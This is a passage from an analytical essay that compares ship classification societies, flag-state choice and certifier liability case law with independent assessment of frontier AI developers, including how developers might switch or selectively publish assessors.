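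The new society can also let the ship trade before reading its full history, because it may issue the interim certificate weeks before the records arrive. If the old society doesn't send the survey status within three working days, the new one may rely on a copy from the owner, who has the most to gain from leaving something out. If the owner can't produce all the required plans, the new society may still grant full class after making a genuine effort to get them and recording an internal review. Missing plans are an old problem. In November 1999, seventeen months after the Erika's transfer, an inspector for Exxon noted that some drawings required by the transfer procedure were missing.

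The agreement doesn't cover every move between societies. It binds only those subject to checks under IACS's quality scheme, so an owner can avoid it by going to a society outside the scheme, provided that the flag state, insurers and charterers will accept the new certificate. According to CRS's *Transfer of class requirements*, ships arriving from such societies may also fall outside the procedure. The obligations lapse six months after a society withdraws class, and they don't cover ships of 100 gross tons or less. More importantly, the old society can pass on only what it recorded, so if a surveyor gave in to a threat and left out a defect, there is no condition of class for that defect to transfer.

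Societies can do more than the agreement requires. According to ABS's *Transfer of Class FAQs*, an ABS surveyor makes a free preliminary visit to older ships, and its chief surveyor must approve large ships over 20 years old. RINA's visit to the Erika at Aliaga served the same purpose. These visits help only if the society is still willing to refuse the ship once the owner has paid for some repairs and wants to start trading.

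### Dropping, narrowing and choosing among AI assessors

A frontier developer that wants an easier result can drop its assessor, as a shipowner can leave a classification society. It can also keep the assessor but narrow the scope of the next assessment, which class rules don't let a shipowner do. If an assessor found that the developer's monitoring of internal agents was weak, the developer could commission the next report on something else, and readers might notice only that a respected assessor had published a new report.

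A developer could also hire several assessors and publicise the most favourable report. Suppose a model has a serious flaw and each of four assessors, working independently, has an 80 percent chance of finding it. If all four must publish, the chance that every report misses the flaw is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. If the developer can choose which report to publish, it needs only one that misses the flaw, and the chance of getting one is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 percent. Real assessors would make some of the same mistakes, which would bring the two figures closer together, but hiring more assessors can still make a published result less reliable if the developer controls which results appear.

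OpenAI's four assessments don't fit this example, because each has a different subject and most of the assessors have agreed on publication plans. There also seems to be no public case of a frontier developer dropping an assessor over a finding, though one could go unnoticed when a short contract lapses. The New York study also gives a reason to watch new assessors, who may need a first well-known client as badly as a new test station needs customers.

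An AI version of the transfer agreement would not have to stop developers from changing assessors. They may have good reasons, such as incompetence, a conflict of interest or a need for different skills. It would have to make the change visible and keep the old findings alive. At a minimum, this would require four things:

- The developer announces when an assessment ends early, is not renewed or becomes narrower, and the assessor may give its own account of why.
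- The old assessor sends the next one a list of unresolved findings, with the date by which the developer agreed to deal with each.
- The next assessor receives the evidence behind those findings, under the same confidentiality terms, and reports what became of them.
- The developer discloses every outside assessment it commissions on a given question, including those it doesn't publish.

For the most serious findings, the rule could follow the treatment of older ships and let only the assessor who raised the problem declare it solved. That would be awkward if the developer had dropped the assessor for incompetence, so someone else would need to settle disputes. Consent could reduce the problem of secrecy. A shipowner authorises the release of the ship's record when applying to a new society, and a developer could give similar permission in its first contract with an assessor.

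Deciding what counts as an unresolved finding would be harder for AI than for ships. A ship surveyor can order a repair, but an AI assessor may conclude only that a model's reasoning is becoming harder to monitor, and the developer may replace the model before anyone agrees on a remedy. Findings about the company's procedures would transfer better to a new assessor. If nobody was reading a monitoring system's alerts in March, the new assessor can check in September whether anyone is, whichever model is running.

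No AI rule adopted in 2026 appears to contain all of this. A developer could use a different auditor for each annual audit the Illinois law requires. Under California's SB 813, the state decides which private AI auditors are fit to be designated independent verification organisations, but designation alone doesn't oblige one verifier to pass its findings to the next. The protected funding that the evaluators request in their open letter would help an assessor who was dropped, but wouldn't give the successor that assessor's findings.

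Individual contracts contain parts of such a rule. Transluce and Apollo may report some of OpenAI's refusals, but only those about work under way, and neither has published a duty to pass unresolved findings to the next assessor. Assessors could agree to ask for the previous assessor's findings before accepting a job, as IACS members do, and those that use the AEF-1 standard could add this requirement to it. A developer could still hire an assessor outside the group, as a shipowner can hire a society outside IACS, so much would depend on whether insurers, customers and governments treated that assessor's report as equally good.

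## Choosing a lenient state

A shipowner can change the government on whose behalf a certificate is issued, as well as the society that issues it. The law of the flag state, where the ship is registered, governs the ship wherever it sails, and on the high seas other states may interfere only in a few cases, such as piracy. Yet the ship's builder, owner and crew can all come from other countries. A Greek company can register a Korean-built tanker in Liberia, hire a Filipino crew and never send the ship to Liberia.

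Each country decides which ships to accept. Some register only ships with ties to them through ownership or crew, according to *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, a guide from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency. Others run an open registry, which lets foreign owners use the national flag, and some don't offer their flag for international trade at all.

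The Convention on the Law of the Sea hardly restricts, in practice, which ships a state may register. Article 91 lets every state set its own conditions for granting ships its nationality. It also requires a "genuine link" between the state and the ship, but doesn't define the link. In 1999 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read this requirement narrowly, in a case about the Saiga, a tanker that Guinea had seized. The tribunal held that the requirement is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other states can't use it to challenge a registration. In practice, then, the genuine link is a duty to supervise a ship after registering it. A 1986 United Nations convention would have required flag states to involve their own nationals in owning or crewing ships, but it has never entered into force.

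Open registration is also a source of revenue for some countries, according to Luo, Fan and Li in *Flag Choice Behaviour in the World Merchant Fleet*. They found that an owner's choice among open registers depended more on the initial registration fee than on the annual dues, which gives a register a reason to keep the initial fee low.

These registers now dominate shipping. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the United Nations trade body, puts the world fleet at 2.5 billion deadweight tons (the weight that ships can carry) at the start of 2026. Liberia had 447 million, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, together about 45 percent. ISL's *SSMR Vol. 08*, from a German shipping research institute, reports that the ten largest open registries hold 55 percent of world tonnage. Most owners are based elsewhere. Greek companies own 397 million tons, more than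 those of any other country, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag.

### An inspector and a supervisor with the same client

The flag state is supposed to check the classification society that certifies ships on its behalf. If the state has no inspectors, it depends on reports from the society, which the shipowner chose and pays. The shipowner also chose the flag state and pays its fees, so a state that strictly supervises a lenient society may lose the shipowners who use that society.

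In the reputation model, an owner's choice of flag state can determine whether a society passes a ship it should fail. Suppose a small society has 50 equal clients and would lose half its business if someone exposed a false pass. It earns more by being honest only if the chance of exposure is above 4 percent. One of its clients has a 22-year-old bulk carrier with badly thinned frames. If the flag state sends its own inspectors to one ship in ten each year, and they would notice such frames 60 percent of the time, they alone create a 6 percent chance of exposure, so the society should refuse the ship. If the owner moves the ship to a flag state with no inspectors, and port inspections create only a 2 percent chance, the society does better by passing the same ship.

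In *Flag and Class*, Laursen (2012) reported that Richard Schiferli, general secretary of the Paris MoU, had found a clear relationship between the flags with the worst inspection records and the societies acting for them. The Paris MoU had begun to list the combinations of flag and society that performed badly. This relationship fits the idea that weak flags and lenient societies make each other worse, but it may also arise because careless owners choose both.

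Delegation can work acceptably. Liberia told Laursen that it recognised only IACS members and audited them itself. The Marshall Islands used its own inspectors alongside the societies. In 2011 St Kitts and Nevis, which had delegated to 13 societies, began checking port inspection results daily and assessing the risk of applicants. It then reported that its detention rate had fallen by 60 percent. The figure is self-reported, and a small fleet's rate can swing widely, but it suggests that a small state can supervise societies if it wants to.

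### Testing the race to the bottom

Critics of open registries argue that competition between them drags down safety everywhere. The argument has four premises:

1. Owners can change flag easily.
2. They prefer flags that demand less.
3. Registers relax enforcement to win their fees.
4. Stricter states have to follow or lose their fleets, and nobody else makes up for the lost oversight.

Owners can change flag. According to Luo and colleagues, 67 percent of vessels flew the flag of a country other than their owner's or operator's by 2008, up from 21.6 percent in the 1970s.

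It is less clear that they all want leniency. Luo and colleagues examined 48,477 cargo ships of more than 400 gross tons, 54 percent of which had "flagged out", meaning they flew a foreign flag. They estimated how each ship's features related to its chance of flagging out, separately for operators from countries with closed registries and operators from countries with open ones. They treated classification by an IACS member as a sign of quality.

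Among operators from closed-registry countries, ships classed by most of the large IACS members were more likely to fly a foreign flag than ships outside IACS. The difference was about 41 percentage points for Nippon Kaiji Kyokai and 17 for ABS, after allowing for age, size, type and other features. Among operators from open-registry countries the pattern reversed, and an ABS-classed ship was about 19 points less likely to fly a foreign flag. Luo and colleagues conclude that operators from traditional maritime countries register good ships abroad to save money, while those from open-registry countries tend to register their worse ships abroad.

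Higher taxes and incomes at home made operators in the first group more likely to flag out, which supports the cost explanation. These operators also appeared to prefer flags that enforced international rules loosely and whose ships were rarely inspected in port, but that had lower rates of ship losses. The evidence for these preferences comes from comparing countries that differ in many other ways, so it is weaker than the evidence about individual ships. In both groups, older ships were more likely to flag out, by roughly 7 to 9 percentage points for every ten years of age. Some owners probably do seek lower repair bills, even if many are mainly escaping taxes and crew costs.

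The premise that registers relax enforcement to win fees fits the largest registers poorly. When Laursen wrote, the Marshall Islands generally refused to register ships over 20 years old. Panama has tightened its screening of new ships, improved its inspections and removed ships, and has returned to the Paris MoU's list of the best-performing flags. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* reports that Panama lost about 5 percent of its tonnage in doing so but kept around 15 percent of the market. Panama lost some business by being stricter, as the argument predicts, but not nearly enough to force it to abandon the stricter approach.

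A large register loses more from a bad reputation than from refusing a few poor ships. Port inspectors give more attention to ships with badly performing flags, as Deutsche Flagge's *Ranking* explains, so a register's worst ships bring extra scrutiny to every owner in it. A new register has few good clients to protect and needs fees. Laursen describes a study of 12 flags, led by Stephen Roberts of Swansea University, which found lower casualty and crew death rates in established open registers than in new ones. Belize and St Vincent and the Grenadines had high casualty rates while their fleets were growing fast. Belize began removing hundreds of potentially dangerous ships in 2003.

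A flag can apparently score well on the shipping industry's performance table, though, and still lose ships at a higher rate. MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026) reports that the five largest open registers, the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands, Malta and Panama, each had at most one negative indicator out of 19. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, compiles the table using criteria that include port inspection results and whether a state has ratified the main conventions. Luo and colleagues found that open registers scored slightly better on average than closed ones in a 2009 edition. Yet the open registers' average loss rate from 1998 to 2007 was 0.135 percent, compared with 0.087 percent for closed ones. Differences in ships and routes could explain some of that gap.

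Stricter states can also compete in ways that need not make ships less safe. China, for example, offered tax exemptions to bring ships back to its register. Port states, insurers and charterers also supply some of the oversight that a weak flag state doesn't. The race to the bottom therefore describes new and fast-growing registers much better than open registries in general. Those small registers can still do harm, because an owner whom Panama rejects needs to find only one that will accept the ship.

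### Tankers that carry sanctioned oil

The hardest current case is the "shadow fleet", tankers that carry oil from sanctioned countries, chiefly Russia and Iran, while avoiding Western controls. Many of these tankers first used open registries. Global Trade Review's *Russian vessels using false flags to transport billions worth of sanctioned oil* cites research by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), which found that six registries with no Russian oil tankers before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine had at least ten each by September 2025. The research also found that 134 ships had changed flag within three months of a sanctions listing. According to ISS, an African security research institute, Cameroon's register grew by 126 percent in a year, allegedly because it accepted such tankers.

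Governments that had imposed sanctions then pressured the registries. CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) reports that Barbados and Palau removed every sanctioned shadow tanker from their registers, and that Panama cut the number on its own by almost two-thirds after May 2025. Registrations in the Comoros collapsed within months of EU and UK sanctions on the private company that runs its register.

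Many owners responded by flying false flags. IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships* explains that IMO's shipping database marks a ship's flag as false when the state whose flag it claims confirms that the ship is not legally registered there. Some of the frauds are crude. The Shipping Tribune's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags* reports that landlocked Malawi discovered a fake Malawi Ship Registry, and that 13 tankers claimed the flag of Tonga, which closed its international register in 2002.

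S&P Global (2025), whose data IMO uses, counted 223 fraudulently registered ships in January 2025. Over the previous decade, there had been an average of about ten new cases a year. IMO's own total had reached 529 by April 2026, according to an IMO statement in The Maritime Executive, *Tackling Fraudulent Registries Together* (2026). Schuler (2026) gives the latest figure, 587, in *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands*.

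| Date | Ships under false flags | What the count covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 223 | All ships | S&P Global |
| October 2025 | 101 | Russian shadow fleet | CREA |
| April 2026 | 529 | All ships | The Maritime Executive |
| June 2026 | 45 | Russian shadow fleet | CREA |
| November 2026 | 587 | All ships | Schuler |

The total number of falsely flagged ships has risen while the Russian number has fallen. The total includes ships of every type and trade, and a ship stays marked as falsely flagged until it registers somewhere else. CREA attributes the Russian decline to detentions. Western navies have good legal grounds for stopping such ships, because the Law of the Sea Convention lets a warship board a ship it reasonably suspects of having no nationality. An EU naval force used this power on 1 December 2026 to board the tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea, and confirmed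 that it was stateless.

A false flag therefore protects an owner less than a genuine flag from a lenient state, and Russia has offered its own flag as an alternative. Between January 2025 and June 2026, 107 ships joined its register, 87 percent of them already under sanctions. More than half had flown a false flag since being sanctioned, so much of the decline in false flags may reflect owners switching to Russia's. New registrations had slowed to three a month by June, but in December President Putin signed a decree to simplify registration, according to gCaptain's *Russia's Putin Fast-tracks Ship Registrations to Expand Fleet* (2026).

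Owners still change flags quickly. The *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a research centre in Kyiv, identified 41 tankers that had carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea since December 2025. Twenty had switched from the flags of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 had already left Equatorial Guinea's flag, mostly for Russia's. In October 2026 Russia used 184 shadow tankers, 93 percent of them more than 15 years old. KSE Institute and CREA both favour tougher action against this trade, but their evidence on flags is consistent with the rise that IMO reports.

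Classification societies have withdrawn too. The Indian society IRClass, an IACS member, had become a certifier for Russian ships after 2022, according to Insurance Journal (2024). In February 2024 the United States sanctioned the Russian shipping company Sovcomflot and 14 tankers. According to a Reuters analysis cited in India Seatrade News' *Indian Class withdrawn on sanctioned Russian tankers*, 12 of the 14 had moved to Russia's own classification society, some after changing society or flag twice in a few months. In spring 2026, 356 of the 529 ships on IMO's list, about two-thirds, had no class.

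Most of these owners are avoiding sanctions rather than repair bills, so the case doesn't show how often ordinary owners look for a lenient flag. It does show the limits of refusing a certificate. A refusal by Liberia or Panama matters to an owner whose customers, insurers and ports demand a respectable flag, but an owner can manage with a poor certificate or none if a buyer wants discounted oil and a port will admit the ship anyway. A false flag also voids the ship's insurance, as CREA's *Flags of inconvenience* (2025) points out, so a coastal state may have to pay for a spill.

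The case also suggests that requiring a genuine link might not solve the problem, because a state can have strong ties to a ship and still have little interest in supervising it. Russia has a closer connection to tankers exporting its oil than Liberia has to most of its fleet. Yet the Russian-flagged gas carrier Arctic Metagaz exploded in March 2026 and drifted through the Mediterranean for over a month. According to CREA, Russia mounted no salvage operation and left Libya, Malta and Italy to deal with the ship.

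### What a frontier developer can move

Changing flag helps a shipowner because the flag state has nearly exclusive authority over a ship on the high seas. A company gets no such protection from incorporating abroad. A developer that incorporates in Bermuda and sells its model to a hospital in Munich still has to obey the law in Munich. The EU's AI Act, for instance, applies to companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are established.

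Incorporation is the easiest thing to move, though taxes and investors may complicate it. Data centres are harder to move, but a developer can build its next one in another country or rent computers there, and it can send a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, over a network. It can choose where to release a model, too. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. A developer could also publish a model's weights from a lenient state for anyone to download. Customers who don't care about assurance could then use the model almost anywhere, much as some buyers accept oil from an unclassed tanker, and no government could recall every copy.

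Customers, however, stay where they are. Staff can move, but a developer can't count on the researchers it needs to follow it to a country chosen for its weak audit law. If they stay in San Francisco, the company remains a Californian employer wherever it is incorporated. A state that wants to host a frontier developer may also need American permission to equip it with chips, because most of the best ones depend on American designs and Taiwanese factories, and the United States already restricts some exports.

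Suppose a developer earns $40 billion a year, 12 percent of it in California and 23 percent in the EU. Its home state passes a law requiring an annual independent audit of every company that develops frontier models there. The developer reincorporates in a country with no such law, moves its research staff there and trains its next model there. If the home state's law applies only to development within the state, it no longer covers the developer.

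Now suppose that California and the EU also make an audit a condition of selling a frontier model. The developer's sales in the two markets are $14 billion a year. If half of that remains after the cost of serving customers, leaving both markets would cost the developer $7 billion a year. Even if an audit costs $20 million and the resulting delays and repairs cost another $1 billion, the developer should accept the audit and keep selling there, so relocating would have gained it very little.

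A small market has much less leverage over a developer. A state that supplies 0.1 percent of the developer's revenue accounts for $40 million, or $20 million after costs, which would barely cover the audit. If the law also required expensive changes that no other market demanded, the developer would do better to leave. An audit law tied to sales therefore works best in a large market, or in several smaller ones that adopt the same requirements.

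The developer may still gain from the move if the sales condition covers only the models it sells. Suppose it trains a powerful model in January, uses it for research until September, and sells only a smaller model that the first one helped to build. California and the EU would require an audit of the smaller model, but the first might escape one. A ship brings its whole hull into port, while a customer of an AI company may receive only a model's answers over a network. To close this gap, California or the EU would have to extend the condition of sale to the developer's internal models and practices, and would need a way to obtain evidence from abroad.

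The other danger is that a large market such as California might accept the host country's audit in place of its own. Governments have good reasons to recognise each other's audits, since repeating one costs money and exposes more secrets. But if the host has no experts, it may accept a report from any assessor the developer chooses and pays, and California would then be relying on the AI equivalent of a weak flag state. It could reduce this risk by accepting audits only from assessors it has approved, and only from countries that re-check some of their assessors' work.

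## What certifiers owe to people harmed by what they certified

When a classification society passes an unsafe ship, the shipowner, others who are harmed, and governments may all sue it, but they have to prove different things. The shipowner can sue for breach of its contract with the society, within any limits the contract sets. Cargo owners, sailors and people who live on a polluted coast usually have no contract with the society. If they sue for negligence, they must first show that the society owed them a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards them. Without that duty, their claim fails even if the surveyor was careless.

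A government may or may not have a contract with the society that certified a ship. Spain, whose coast the tanker Prestige polluted in 2002, was not a party to the contract between ABS and the ship's owner. A flag state that has authorised a society to issue certificates has its own agreement with that society, and may use it to recover money that a court orders the state to pay victims.

### The Nicholas H

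The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Marc Rich & Co AG v Bishop Rock Marine Co Ltd* (1995), usually called the Nicholas H after the ship involved. The bulk carrier was taking lead and zinc concentrate from South America to Italy and the Black Sea when a crack appeared in its hull on 20 February 1986. It anchored off San Juan, Puerto Rico, where more cracks developed. At the US Coast Guard's urging, a surveyor for the ship's classification society, Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK), came aboard. On 25 February he recommended permanent repairs, which meant unloading the cargo and putting the ship in dry dock.

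The owners objected to the expense. On 2 March the surveyor changed his mind and let the ship sail with temporary repairs. The new welds cracked the next day, and on 9 March the ship sank. Nobody died, but the cargo, worth more than $6 million, was lost.

The cargo owners settled with the shipowner for about $500,000. That was the most the shipowner had to pay, because the law ties an owner's maximum liability to the ship's tonnage, not the size of the loss. The cargo owners then sued NKK for the remainder, about $5.7 million.

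To get an answer on the law first, the parties agreed to assume that the surveyor had been careless, that his carelessness had sunk the ship and that he could have foreseen the danger to the cargo. The courts therefore decided only whether NKK owed the cargo's owners a duty of care, not whether the surveyor had actually been careless. The trial judge held that NKK did owe them a duty, the Court of Appeal held that it did not, and the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found for NKK by four votes to one.

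Lord Steyn, who gave the majority's reasons, applied a test with three parts. The harm must be foreseeable, the relationship between the parties must be close enough, and it must be "fair, just and reasonable" to impose a duty. He was willing to assume that the relationship was close enough, so the case turned on fairness. He considered these points:

- **Indirect harm.** The shipowner was mainly responsible for sending out a seaworthy ship, and NKK's role was secondary. A surveyor who dropped a lighted cigarette into a hold full of combustible cargo would be in a different position.
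- **No reliance.** The cargo owners had no contact with NKK and apparently didn't know that it had surveyed the damage. They had relied on the shipowner.
- **The bargain between shipowners and cargo owners.** An international code, the Hague Rules, sets out what a carrier owes to the owners of cargo, and the tonnage limits cap what it pays. Both sides buy insurance on that basis. If societies had to pay the rest, they would pass the cost to shipowners through fees or indemnities, and the shipowners would lose the benefit of the cap.
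- **NKK's public role.** NKK was a non-profit body doing safety work that states would otherwise have to do. The threat of claims might make it more defensive.
- **The number of possible claims.** NKK carried out an average of 14,500 surveys a year, and Lord Steyn saw no reason why a duty should apply to emergency surveys but not to routine ones.
- **Cost and delay.** Insurers could no longer settle cargo claims so simply between themselves. Societies might also refuse to survey the ships that most needed it.

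He gave little weight to the first two points and based his decision on the combined effect of the others. He added that cargo owners could easily insure against any loss they couldn't recover from the shipowner.

Lord Lloyd dissented, seeing this as an ordinary case of careless work that had destroyed someone's property. The surveyor had no legal power to stop the ship, but Lord Lloyd thought it inconceivable that the owners would have sailed against the surveyor's advice. He compared the surveyor with a ship repairer, who is liable for cargo that his bad work ruins. His example was a fitter who secures an inspection cover with four bolts instead of the usual six, and the sea gets in. If the fitter would be liable for choosing four bolts himself, Lord Lloyd could not see why a surveyor who had carelessly told him that four were enough should escape liability.

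Lord Lloyd also rejected the majority's reasons for protecting societies. Much of the world's bulk cargo travels under contracts to which the Hague Rules don't automatically apply, and he thought a surveyor's duty shouldn't depend on which form of contract the cargo owner signed. He didn't think non-profit status justified protection either, since hospitals are non-profit and owe visitors the same standard of care as betting shops do. An NKK executive had doubted that the society could survive such claims. Lord Lloyd was sceptical, noting that ABS, also non-profit, had earned $11 million on revenues of $122 million in 1990. The court had heard no evidence of what the extra insurance would cost.

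Lord Lloyd was right that the majority offered argument but no evidence for its forecast of harm to world trade. His answer to the fear of endless claims is less convincing. He would have limited the duty to a surveyor called to a damaged ship with cargo on board, and excluded periodic surveys. But if a surveyor carelessly misses a crack at an annual survey, the next cargo may be lost in the same way, and its owners could reasonably ask why they could not sue too.

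### Which of these reasons apply to AI

The majority's most distinctive reason depends on shipping's treaties, so it would not carry over to AI. No treaty caps a frontier developer's liability or divides the risk between the developer and the people its models harm, so a claim against an assessor would not disrupt any international agreement. The point about insurance doesn't transfer well either. Cargo owners routinely insure their goods, but a patient injured by a hospital's AI system has probably never considered insuring against that. Business customers are closer to cargo owners, because their contracts with a developer can settle who bears which losses.

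Other reasons apply to AI about as well as they did to ships. The developer builds and runs the model, so the assessor will usually contribute to any harm only indirectly. An assessor might turn down the models that most need examining. The public-service argument would help METR, a non-profit, more than Accenture, which sells its evaluations.

The precedent also has a large gap, because the majority in the Nicholas H decided only what NKK owed to the owners of cargo. Lord Lloyd thought it almost self-evident that the surveyor owed a duty to the crew, whose lives depended on his advice, and NKK's own barrister was inclined to agree. An AI assessor therefore could not safely assume from the case that it owes nothing to people who are physically injured.

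### American courts and the price of a survey

In the United States, the main precedent on claims by clients is *Sundance Cruises v. American Bureau of Shipping* (1993). The cruise ship Sundancer struck a rock off western Canada in 1984 and sank, and its owner sued ABS, which had recently classed the ship, for $264 million. ABS had charged $85,000, and the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, treated the gap between the two sums as strong evidence that the parties had never meant ABS to guarantee the ship. A Bahamian statute also protected ABS from liability for the safety certificates it had issued on behalf of the Bahamas.

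The claim was about 3,100 times the fee. Even if ABS had spent the whole fee on insurance, the premium would have covered the risk only if fewer than one such job in 3,100 led to a loss that large. This is a good reason to think that an owner who pays $85,000 hasn't bought a guarantee. It is a weaker reason for freeing a certifier from all liability, because fees can rise and contracts can cap it. An electrician may also charge little for work that could burn down a house. The argument doesn't obviously apply to strangers, who never agreed to the fee.

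Third parties who had no contract with a classification society have occasionally won damages from it. In *Otto Candies v. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai* (2003), another federal appeals court upheld damages against the society, NKK, for a company that bought a ship NKK had certified and then found defects. NKK knew that this buyer had made the certificate a condition of the purchase. The court stressed that such liability should remain narrow. An AI assessor that writes a report for a named hospital or insurer would be in a similar position to NKK, and would be more exposed to liability than one that publishes a report for anyone to read.

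According to ITIC's *Prestige*, Spain sued ABS over the Prestige in New York in May 2003, for $5 billion. In 2010 the trial court held that ABS owed Spain no duty, even to avoid reckless conduct, because the two had no earlier relationship. On appeal, Spain conceded that there were good policy reasons to exempt classification societies from liability for ordinary negligence, and argued only that the exemption should not cover recklessness.

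In *Reino de España v. American Bureau of Shipping* (2012), the Second Circuit left open whether a classification society owes a duty to a coastal state. The court assumed for the sake of argument that ABS owed the duty Spain claimed, but held that Spain had not produced enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that ABS had recklessly breached it. Because of Spain's concession, the court did not consider negligence.

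Much of Spain's evidence concerned what ABS had done after the Erika sank in 1999. ABS had proposed stricter surveys of old tankers and announced that societies needed to adopt them "immediately". One proposal required two surveyors at major surveys. It took effect on 1 July 2001, six weeks after the Prestige had completed its last major survey with at most one surveyor present at a time. Another would have required yearly inspections inside ballast tanks, but it didn't cover the tank that Spain blamed for the disaster, which could carry either cargo or ballast. The judges did not think a delay in adopting a better rule was reckless in itself.

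Spain also pointed out that ABS's head office had renewed the ship's class after seeing only a summary of the steel measurements. The judges answered that a field office had reported reviewing the measurements, and that nobody had shown why head office did no more. In August 2002, three months before the sinking, the ship's master had allegedly sent a fax warning of grave defects. The fax was addressed to an ABS subsidiary, and there was no evidence that it reached ABS itself.

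Spain's strategy made its case harder to win. To have American law apply, Spain had to argue that the wrongdoing took place at ABS's American headquarters. It could then make little use of mistakes by the surveyors who had examined the ship in China and the United Arab Emirates, although they were best placed to find the defects.

ABS had not required a computer analysis of metal fatigue for older ships, and in their ruling the judges counted it strongly in ABS's favour that no other society had either. If courts took the same approach to AI, assessors would have a partial defence for skipping a useful test if they all skipped it. Spain also tried to use ABS's public calls for stricter rules as evidence against it. That failed, but a cautious lawyer might still advise an AI assessor not to publish a list of tests it ought to be doing.

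### The Erika and claims of state immunity

French courts reached the opposite result over the Erika. *Clemente et autres c/ Conseil Général de la Vendée et autres* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2010) records that an investigating judge sent RINA, the oil company Total and others to criminal trial in 2006. Victims can claim damages in French criminal trials, and in 2008 the trial court ordered Total and three other parties to pay €192 million. energia.gr's *Total Loses Appeal Over 1999 Erika Oil Spill* reports that the appeal judges confirmed in 2010 that RINA and the tanker's owner and manager were also at fault.

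RINA appealed again, to the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, and lost in September 2012. Its best argument rested on the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, a treaty that directs claims for tanker spills to the shipowner and bars them against several other groups, including anyone who performs services for the ship. According to IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025), a history of the Prestige litigation, the court accepted that RINA belonged to a protected group but held that it had lost the protection because its recklessness had caused the damage. RINA had classed the tanker after a hurried survey and an inadequate check of the repairs.

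The French and American rulings had different outcomes, but in both, the society's liability depended on recklessness. The French judges could look directly at how RINA had surveyed the Erika, while the American judges were looking for recklessness at a head office thousands of miles from the ship.

Societies have another possible defence when they work for a flag state. Under the international rule of state immunity, one country's courts don't judge another country's sovereign acts. A society that issues safety certificates for Panama can argue that it is exercising Panama's authority and therefore shares Panama's immunity.

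The ferry Al Salam Boccaccio '98, which flew Panama's flag, sank in the Red Sea in 2006, killing more than 1,000 people. Survivors and victims' relatives sued two Rina companies in Genoa, where the companies were based, over their classification and certification of the ship. The companies claimed immunity because they had acted for Panama, and the EU's Court of Justice considered that argument in *LG v. Rina* (2020).

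The court held that a society acting for a state has immunity only if it used public powers, meaning powers beyond those that private parties have in dealing with each other. It noted that Rina had inspected the ship for a fee, under a commercial contract with the shipowner, and that its task was to check the ship against requirements that others had set. It left the final assessment to the Italian court. The ruling settled when victims may bring such a claim in Europe, but did not decide whether Rina had been at fault.

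The shipowner's fee is the usual reason for doubting a society's independence, but here it helped to show that the work was commercial, which made it easier for victims to sue. On this reasoning, an AI assessor hired by a developer would find it hard to claim immunity, even if a government had approved the assessor. An assessor with the power to order a model withdrawn would have a stronger claim to immunity.

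### Two claims over the Prestige that are still undecided

France and the 1992 Fund have pursued ABS in Bordeaux for far longer than Spain did in New York. The 1992 Fund is one of the International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), intergovernmental bodies that pay victims of tanker spills when the damage exceeds the shipowner's liability cap. For the Prestige, the cap was €22.8 million, and the owner's capped liability and the fund together provided €171.5 million. Spain's Supreme Court valued the losses at €1,439 million, of which €885 million was for pollution damage and the rest for purely environmental and moral damage.

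| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2010 | France sues three ABS companies for €67.5 million in clean-up costs |
| October 2012 | The 1992 Fund brings its own claim |
| March 2014 | The Bordeaux court of first instance rules that ABS has state immunity |
| March 2017 | The Bordeaux Court of Appeal rejects immunity for classification work |
| April 2019 | The Cour de cassation upholds the appeal ruling |
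| February 2025 | The court of first instance now rejects immunity too, but holds that both claims came too late |
| By November 2025 | France and the 1992 Fund have both appealed |

France's original claim against ABS alleged negligence (IOPC Funds, 2010). ABS's immunity defence succeeded at first (IOPC Funds, 2016), but failed once the higher courts separated the society's two jobs, classification and statutory certification. The Cour de cassation (2019) treated them as distinct activities under different legal rules. Only certification, carried out with special authority from the flag state, could entitle a private body to that state's immunity, and France was suing over classification. As earlier sections described, the same surveyor often does both on the same visit, so a claimant can avoid the immunity defence by suing over the classification survey.

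The 2025 ruling depended on when the claims were filed. The Civil Liability Convention allows six years from the incident, so a claim governed by it had to begin by 13 November 2008. France sued in 2010. The 1992 Fund sued on 30 October 2012, two weeks before the end of the ten-year period that, according to the Fund, French law would allow.

ABS's argument comes from the Erika case, even though RINA lost it. In 2012 the Cour de cassation accepted that a classification society performs services for the ship and so falls under the convention. If that is right, the convention's shorter time limit may also apply to the society. The 1992 Fund replies that the protected group includes only people who do work like a pilot's, on board and while the ship is under way. It argues that a society serves the owner, not the ship. The Fund's reading seems more natural, since a surveyor assesses the ship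 rather than helping to navigate it as a pilot does.

The 1992 Fund has had to narrow its claim to about €14.4 million, for payments relating to France and Portugal. It accepts that the American ruling binds it where it stands in Spain's place, so it can't recover what it paid in Spain. Even if the appeals succeed, the fund would have to prove that ABS had been negligent.

IOPC Funds (2025) confirmed both appeals in November 2025. IOPC Funds (2026) listed no papers on the Prestige among those planned for its May 2026 meeting, so the appeals were probably still pending then. Judges in Bordeaux have spent more than fifteen years on whether anyone may sue ABS there, and they have not yet decided whether it surveyed the ship carelessly. A threat of damages this remote can have little influence on a surveyor's decision during a survey.

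### What a flag state can recover

Victims may also sue the flag state for certifying an unsafe ship. An EU law, Directive 2009/15, requires each member state's agreement with a recognised organisation to let the state recover money from the society if a court or arbitrator makes the state compensate victims. The amount depends on how badly the society behaved:

- If it acted wilfully or with gross negligence, the state can recover in full for the share of the damage that the society caused.
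- If its negligence or recklessness caused death or injury, the agreement may cap the amount, but at no less than €4 million.
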